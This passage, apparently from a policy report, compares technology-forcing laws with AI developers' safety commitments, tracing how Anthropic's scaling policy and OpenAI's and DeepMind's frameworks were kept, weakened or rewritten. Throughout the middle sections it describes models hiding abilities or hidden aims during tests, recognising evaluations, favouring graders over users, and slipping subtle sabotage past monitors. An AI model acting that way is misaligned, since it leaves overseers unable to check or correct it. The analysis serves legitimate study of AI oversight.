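Some kind of prototype existed in every case, so a prototype alone is not enough. Which part was missing mattered more. Carmakers in 1970 needed to make a known device durable, and chemical companies in 1987 needed to make known molecules cheap and safe. Carmakers in 1990 needed a battery that no one could yet sell them. None of the cases began without a known method, the hardest of the three grades, so they include no example of a kept promise of that kind.

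The clearest difference is that in the two successes and in Sweden, the people who had to find a solution would themselves lose if they failed. California's reactor ban and the American fuel contracts also penalized failure, but the losses fell on utilities under the ban and on taxpayers under the contracts, and neither group could build a repository.

The penalty also has to be one that a government will impose. No EPA administrator was likely to shut down the car industry in 1975, and carmakers knew it. Interim limits gave the agency an option between a shutdown and no penalty. In 1996, California's regulators dropped their early targets and got only demonstration cars in return, which gave carmakers much less reason to keep working on the technology.

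Competition helped for a similar reason. When Honda met a limit, its rivals could no longer argue that meeting it was impossible. Dugoua points out that a chemical company that held back a new substitute risked a competitor patenting it first. The Department of Energy had no rival that could embarrass it or take over the job.

The evidence that a near deadline helps is weaker than the evidence for the other conditions. The promise with the shortest deadline was kept, and the British permits, which had no deadline, produced nothing. But the Montreal target was met with an eleven-year deadline, while California missed its eight-year one. A distant deadline may work when smaller steps fall due along the way, as they did under Montreal. Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since governments that set near deadlines are usually also willing to punish failure.

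### Mandates that people forget

The cases above also make technology forcing look more reliable than it is, because people write histories of the converter and the ozone layer but seldom write about rules that faded away. Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Clean Air Act probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history, which is a good reason not to treat it as typical.

People remember the same act for its limits on cars, but it also required healthy air across the country by the mid-1970s, a promise the government did not keep. Los Angeles still fails the federal ozone standard. Carmakers could not sell cars until they met their limits, while the air quality deadline fell on states, which would have had to restrict driving and industry to meet it.

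In the same years, American regulators also required the same carmakers to fit automatic protection for front-seat passengers, meaning airbags or self-fastening belts, in cars built from July 1973. Carmakers sued, a court sent the rule back, and successive governments postponed, weakened or cancelled it. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, so the technology was arguably closer to ready than the converter had been in 1970. Carmakers did not have to start phasing in automatic protection until their 1987 models, and airbags became compulsory in all new cars about a decade after that.

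To estimate fairly how often technology-forcing laws succeed, researchers would need to list every such law when governments adopted it, including those later dropped, and follow each to its deadline. Jiang and colleagues did this for corporate emissions targets and found that almost a third had disappeared. Nobody seems to have done it for technology-forcing laws, so the successes show that such promises can be kept, but not how often.

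## Which AI safety commitments rely on unsolved alignment research?

AI developers can keep some of their safety promises with ordinary engineering, but nobody yet knows how to keep others. The hardest ones require a developer to show that a very capable model is not pursuing hidden aims. Carmakers in 1970 had a crude catalytic converter to improve, but AI developers have no comparable tool for checking a model's aims.

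### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework usually has five parts. The developer lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, designs tests for them, and sets the score that counts as a warning. It then specifies the safeguards each ability requires and what it will do if they are not ready.

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet reliable enough to be a serious threat. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed a limited ability to act on their own.

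To test whether a model could act alone, Anthropic proposed tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a program that copies itself to poorly protected machines on a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning.

Anthropic also needed to avoid training past the danger point between tests. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that would have produced the same model without improvements in training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and aimed to set the warning level so that a model at that level would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that scored just below the warning level in one test would have four times as much effective compute by the next, and would still need half as much again to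 reach the danger point.

If a model triggered the warning and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too strict. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and executives would consider deleting them.

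The scheme assumes that a developer can measure its distance from a danger it has never seen. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company reported a year later, in October 2024, that its techniques could not confidently predict the sixfold buffer and that it had relied on rough predictions.

### The levels that Anthropic left open

Anthropic's 2023 policy described safeguards in detail only up to ASL-3. In the summary table, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4's dangerous abilities and tests before training an ASL-3 model, and the entry for ASL-5 and above was an ellipsis. The policy compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it", and Anthropic explained in its announcement that ASL-4 was too far from present systems to define.

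Anthropic acknowledged that the higher safety levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs" to give positive evidence that a model was safe, which was generally not possible at the time. Its tentative sketch of ASL-4 called for an "affirmative case" that a model would not try, on its own initiative, to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Making that case would take progress in training, testing and interpretability (the study of what a model computes internally). Anthropic also expected that protecting such a model from theft would need new security research and several years of planning.

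Anthropic's policy was better designed, as a technology-dependent pledge, than most climate plans. Australia's 2021 plan did not name the breakthroughs it relied on and promised only a review if they failed to appear. Anthropic identified the missing research, promised to stop scaling up its models if the safeguards fell behind, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But the policy was voluntary, and the board could change it after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The board made extensive changes in 2026.

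Anthropic had good reasons not to define the upper levels in 2023, since tests written that early could easily have missed the dangers of later models. But a company that promises to define a standard later can keep its promise by choosing an easy one, and it will be choosing when it already has a model near the threshold and competitors close behind. Sweden's 1977 fuelling law set a standard of complete safety from the start and left the utilities to find a method, whereas Anthropic left both the standard and the method for later.

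### What engineers can build and what someone must discover

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out dangerous abilities alongside the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, which makes it easier to separate the plans from the recommendations.

One threshold is reached when a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers (separate AI models that screen requests and answers), access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. The company expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for the industry but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

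These filters can fail, but a developer can measure how well they work by checking whether experts can get weapon instructions past them. Engineers can then fix any weakness the experts find and test again.

Another threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument either that training has not given its models dangerous goals, on purpose or by accident, or that the models would probably not cause a catastrophe on their own even if it had. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, to assess its models' alignment systematically, partly with interpretability, and to publish reports that outsiders review. It could do all of this and still lack the strong argument. It says it cannot, on its own,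 guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

The table sorts the main commitments and recommendations by the grades of missing technology used for climate pledges.

| What the developer has to do | What is missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Block requests for help with known weapons | Nothing basic, but the filters need constant repair | In use |
| Protect model weights from ordinary criminals | Nothing basic | In use |
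| Protect model weights from the best-resourced states | Security beyond what companies have achieved | Partly developed |
| Show that a model is too weak to sabotage safety work unnoticed | Better tests of ability | In use, while models are weak |
| Show that a highly capable model has no dangerous aims | A reliable way to check aims as well as behaviour | No known method |

At first, when sabotage is only just plausible, Anthropic's policy allows a developer to rely heavily on the argument that a model is too weak to do harm. As models improve, the developer has to rely more on restricting and monitoring them, and on evidence about what they are inclined to do.

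Anthropic was already close to that point in February 2026. Its rules at the time required an affirmative case about misaligned goals once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

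### Why it is hard to show that a model has no hidden aims

Developers learn how a model behaves mostly by testing it, and they can test only a small sample of the situations it will meet. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about once in 3,300 uses. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to 300 daily failures. This would be tolerable for most products, but it is much less reassuring if a single act of sabotage could do lasting damage.

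This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, the number of trials matters much less than how often the model mistakes a test for real use.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model without one always passes the test. If the test would expose a hidden aim 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 0.6 percent. If the model usually recognises the test, so that the test would expose a hidden aim only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9 percent. Running a thousand more tests of the same kind would add little, because the model would recognise them in the same way.

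In 2023, Anthropic warned that a misaligned ASL-4 model might hide its abilities during testing. Developers still face this problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. One difficulty it discusses with fixed tests is that models may know they are being tested.

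Training can make the evidence even less reliable. A model that is honest only when it expects a grader to check will earn the same grades as an honest model, so training on grades alone cannot favour the honest one. If developers find bad behaviour in a test and train against it, the model's score will improve whether it drops the behaviour or learns to avoid it only in situations like the test.

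The people assessing an AI system's risks may also depend on that system to do the work. Anthropic's 2026 policy warns that highly capable AI may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be good at manipulating evidence. It therefore calls for very high standards of proof at that stage, when developers would find them hardest to meet.

### What developers have promised

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the broadest commitment. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below them. They also promised to keep investing in their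 ability to assess and reduce risks.

The Seoul text does not mention alignment by name. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside advice, so whether the promise covers a model with hidden aims depends on the company's framework. If a company includes a threshold for hidden aims, the Seoul text commits it to stop unless it can show that the risk is low, and how to show that is still an unsolved problem.

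#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind (2025) added "deceptive alignment" to its framework in February 2025, meaning the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. The company would test whether a model had basic instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out that a step such as concealing a plan would serve a goal. It would then use automated monitoring to look for signs of such reasoning. DeepMind did not expect monitoring to be enough for models with much stronger reasoning and encouraged other researchers to help develop something better.

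The next version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in September 2025, committed the company to very little on misalignment. It linked the thresholds for most dangerous abilities to criteria for how much risk the company would accept, but it set no such criteria for misalignment because those thresholds were "exploratory and intended for illustration only". In April 2026 the company merged misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. It also added a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to avoid notice and to understand its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

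DeepMind has therefore mainly promised to watch for the problem. This accurately reflects the state of the science, but it gives outsiders little to hold the company to.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's rules are more firmly worded. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

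The commitment depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on an online forum, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for either misuse or misalignment. Testers can at least count successful attacks when they assess misuse, but OpenAI would have to decide how much evidence is enough for misalignment without an agreed way to measure it.

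In September 2026 OpenAI announced the first model to reach a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The required safeguards included protection against criminal misuse and alignment and monitoring of the model itself. A threshold for an ordinary misuse risk can therefore also require alignment, because a model that can break into systems alone is dangerous if it does so without being instructed to.

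Later that month the company called for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns through trial and reward. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Developers can write the documents now, but cannot yet make arguments as strong as an aircraft manufacturer's.

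#### Superintelligence

OpenAI's promises about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, depend most heavily on alignment research that has not yet been done. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to solve the alignment problem within four years. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this needed more technical work.

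On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further, writing in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in alignment and security grew.

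They also wrote that even if developers aligned an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", so alignment alone might not make such a system safe to build.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to judge when a model's abilities have reached a threshold. It did not propose a unit for measuring safety. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would show that people can monitor a model well enough.

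#### A date for interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the research goal that most resembles a climate target. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tools he wanted to a brain scan and worried that extremely capable systems might arrive by 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

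If researchers achieved this, a developer could look for hidden aims inside the model without relying only on its behaviour. That would address the problem of models recognising tests, unless a model could also disguise its internal workings. But detecting "most" problems is not enough for a strong safety argument, because the tools could easily miss a well-hidden aim. The essay also does not require Anthropic to stop building stronger models if interpretability falls short in 2027.

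### Where the research stands

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported one of the more encouraging results, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested whether good behaviour learned in one setting would carry over to very different ones. After they trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped.

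They also trained a model on cases that resembled the test. Its test score improved, but it did no better in separate audits. This experiment showed the weakness described above, because anyone who looked only at the test score would have thought the training had worked.

The result supports teaching models reasons and principles over drilling them on examples, but it comes from older models and from situations where the researchers could recognise misbehaviour. It does not show what would happen with a model whose work they could not check.

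Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less hopeful about the field as a whole. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This describes what often happens, so it is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over well. To make a strong safety argument, a developer needs to know in advance which training will carry over, and to which situations.

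In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and OpenAI studied how training can lead a model to seek high grades. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often.

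The run contained no safety training, so the study does not show how often a released product would behave this way, and a single run may not be typical. But leaving out safety training made it possible to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In ordinary use, the answer that would earn the highest grade is usually the one the user wants, so a test can distinguish a model that optimizes for grades from a helpful one only if its designers think of a case where those answers differ.

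None of these studies found a model with a secret long-term plan. Seeking good grades is a much simpler motive, but it still weakens the argument a developer has to make, because a grade-seeking model would have a reason to look aligned whenever it thought someone was checking.

### The case for optimism

Some people in the field expect developers to keep these promises without first solving alignment completely, partly because a developer may be able to contain a model it does not fully trust. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes overlapping protections, including sandboxes (closed computer environments that limit what a model can reach), alignment tests before the company uses a model internally, and close monitoring afterwards. A badly aligned model would have to get past several of these protections to do serious harm.

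These measures are mostly engineering, and their computing overhead seems manageable. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If containment works well enough, it could move the hardest commitments from the grade with no known method to the grade that requires improving existing methods.

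Containment works best while overseers can recognise harmful work. A monitor can flag a model that tries to copy itself to an outside server. A small, deliberate flaw in thousands of lines of research code is harder to notice, especially if the model is better at writing such code than its overseers. Containment can therefore help while models are dangerous but people can still check what they do, though nobody knows how long that period will last.

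Optimists also point out that alignment methods have improved as models have. Models that better understand language and human intentions are easier to teach with reasons, as Kutasov and colleagues did, than simpler systems that can only copy examples. On this view, greater ability helps alignment, though it also makes failures more dangerous. The reward-seeking study suggests that greater ability can hinder alignment too, since further training made o3 attend more to its grader.

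The most ambitious hope is that AI will do the alignment research. Models can run many experiments quickly and might need much less time to find a method that would take people decades. This could well speed up work whose results researchers can check, such as finding a flaw that a colleague has planted in a model. The hardest part is knowing whether to trust an AI's argument that an AI is trustworthy. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but nobody has yet stated "this model has no dangerous aims" in a form that a computer could check.

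## What happened to AI commitments when they were put to the test?

AI developers have mostly kept their safety commitments when that meant building something engineers already knew how to build or delaying one product. They have missed or rewritten commitments that would have taken a large share of their computing power or stopped them from building stronger models. The record is short because the oldest of these commitments date from 2023, and nearly all of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

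### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problem of controlling AI far more capable than people, which the company admitted it did not know how to solve. It also promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over the four years. Nobody could guarantee the scientific result, but OpenAI could keep its promise of computing power without any new discovery.

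The team never received anything close to that amount, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said that its computing power came through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of these people said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

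The promise was also vague. Nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or a little for three years and most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount, supplied every year, would be 20 percent of the company's computing power in the first year and 2.5 percent in the fourth. If OpenAI spread that fifth over the four years, the team's share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. Under the third schedule, most of the computing power was not yet due when the team closed, so OpenAI could have argued that it had not broken its promise.

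Five of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage grew worse after November 2023, though another said it had existed from the start. That month Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to get it more chips.

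In May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months into its planned four years, and reassigned those who remained. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach that prioritized testing models under development over theoretical work on controlling future ones.

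Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the report. Some of the sources feared losing shares they had already earned, because departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company. But Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the main point does not rest on anonymous sources alone. The four-year goal falls due in July 2027, but the team that was supposed to meet it no longer exists. The public learned about the shortfall from staff, which makes this a quiet revision, much like those of most companies whose climate targets disappeared.

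### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its exception

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), committing to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's policy always let the company loosen its rules in response to rivals, and version 2 widened that exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the policy research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could use the exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2, from October 2024, it was enough for another developer to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds,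 or be about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

Anthropic's changelog for version 2 lists eleven notable changes, including one to how often the company would test its models, but omits the wider exception. The new wording was in the published policy, but a reader who relied on the changelog would have missed it. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made every commitment conditional in principle, while many people believed the promise to pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

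Anthropic eased two more requirements in 2025 and listed both in the changelog. In March, version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels and that it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, on the grounds that few employees could do so and that misuse through ordinary access was the more likely danger. Both arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic made the changes shortly before it put its first models under ASL-3, when the old wording would have required more work.

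### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The main changes were these:

| | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable | Promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Future safety levels | Required safeguards for higher levels, though Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4 | Recommendations for the whole industry |
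| Theft of models by states | Company commitment to stronger security | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Affirmative case about misaligned goals once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Higher threshold, where a strong safety argument is only a recommendation |
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards as a minimum |
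| Reporting | Reports tied to particular models | Risk Reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its compliance officer, its anonymous channel for staff complaints and a yearly outside check on procedure. It added a category for sabotage by AI systems and removed radiological and nuclear weapons, a change that Williams and Freund say it did not explain. The roadmap's goals are not binding, but the company promised to grade its own progress publicly.

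Version 3.0 abolished the threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, along with the duty to make the affirmative case. The timing looks bad, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had written that it was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. But the rewrite was already in progress, and Anthropic had just published a report on the model's sabotage risk that covered some of the same ground.

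Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that a stronger model was available before they ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain evidence of a crossing did not persuade them.

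Governments had also moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness. Finally, Anthropic thought it could not build the higher safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic rejected the option of defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

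All three reasons support the view that the 2023 promise was badly designed, but they don't show that keeping it would have been worse. For that, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise in advance, without having to invoke the exception.

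### When Anthropic would still wait

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains the commitments that replaced the promise to pause. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it has one or loses its lead |
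| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those rivals, and to delay until it does |
| Rivals are close behind, and at least one cannot make a strong safety argument | No promise to delay |

The last row is the most likely situation in a close race, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which situation applies. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

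The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a competitor clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

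OpenAI's clause resembles version 2 of Anthropic's policy, under which the company started with strict safeguards and could relax them if another developer was careless. Williams and Freund note that version 3 reverses the starting point, so that Anthropic begins with what it can do alone and goes further if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer followed the older rule, one careless release anywhere could loosen everyone's safeguards, while under the newer rule no developer would have to be the first to go further if the race stayed close. The older rule is better while most developers are careful, but it requires them to promise more than any of them can guarantee.

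### Did Anthropic break its word?

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and really pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option. The second would have given the company an incentive to argue that each extra risk was small. The old rules similarly discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause.

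They still worried that other companies would weaken their policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic would be evaluating itself. They added that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that a company that would not keep its promise should say so early, but insisted that the promise was still broken. The evidence is mostly what Anthropic's staff had told people. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger later said that his comment was about what the conditions were, not whether they could change. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound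 the company.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, defended the new version as an improvement but conceded that he and others had presented the old commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be. He also remembered staff discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025, four months before Anthropic published version 2.2, which still contained the "public commitment".

Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, and it followed its own procedure when it did. But people decided whether to work for the company, and whether to press for laws instead, based partly on what its employees told them. On that evidence, Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic broke a promise. Williams and Freund are also right that it did so unusually openly. It announced the change, gave its reasons and published the old and new texts nine months before the new policy faced a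 serious test.

### A threshold met in a securities filing

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The statement appeared in an amended version of the filing that companies must submit before selling shares to the public in the United States. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions of the relevant paragraph:

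- 26 October: Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- 2 November: Anthropic had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- 10 November: Anthropic had met it, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and not by what it had observed from current models.

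A company can meet the threshold in two ways under the version now in force. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is not close to this. The second is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would have had without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it ever had without that help. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

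Doubling progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. Doubled progress would multiply it by 81 in a year, not 18.

Anthropic had narrowed this definition in July, so that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. Four months later it declared that it had met the narrower version, which weakens any suspicion that it had changed the definition to put the threshold out of reach.

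Allowing expectations to count is sensible, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waited for them would respond late. But it also makes the decision hard to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Its report on Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, says the model has not met the threshold but calls that assessment uncertain.

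### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own estimate five days before the filing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

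METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, which is relevant to the last condition in Anthropic's definition.

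METR's central estimate falls slightly short of Anthropic's threshold, because METR compared the present with an earlier period, while the policy calls for a comparison with a world without AI's help. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and the actual pace is about 1.7 times the pace without AI. If the pace has tripled, that ratio is about 2.1. So the evidence from current models doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met, which fits with Anthropic's decision to rely on what it expected.

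Outsiders cannot settle the question from what METR was free to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Zinner notes that METR's list of withheld material includes forecasts for future models, the evidence on which Anthropic based its decision.

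METR had already faulted Anthropic's account of AI research in May, when it judged that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private text METR read also called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of Anthropic's figures.

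METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Williams and Freund had counted Risk Reports among the main compensations for the lost promise to pause, and these reviews partly support that hope. The reports gave METR something to check, but the public version was more reassuring than the private one, and readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both.

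### What the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to carry out the logging, alignment assessments and externally reviewed reports it had planned for this point. It must also complete ambitious security research and become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its own safeguards. Much of this work was already under way, including the security projects, which Anthropic had launched by April 2026.

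It is unclear how much of this has become stricter since 10 November. The detailed rule requiring outside review applies when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not. A threshold that only future models would meet may therefore not trigger the rule. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

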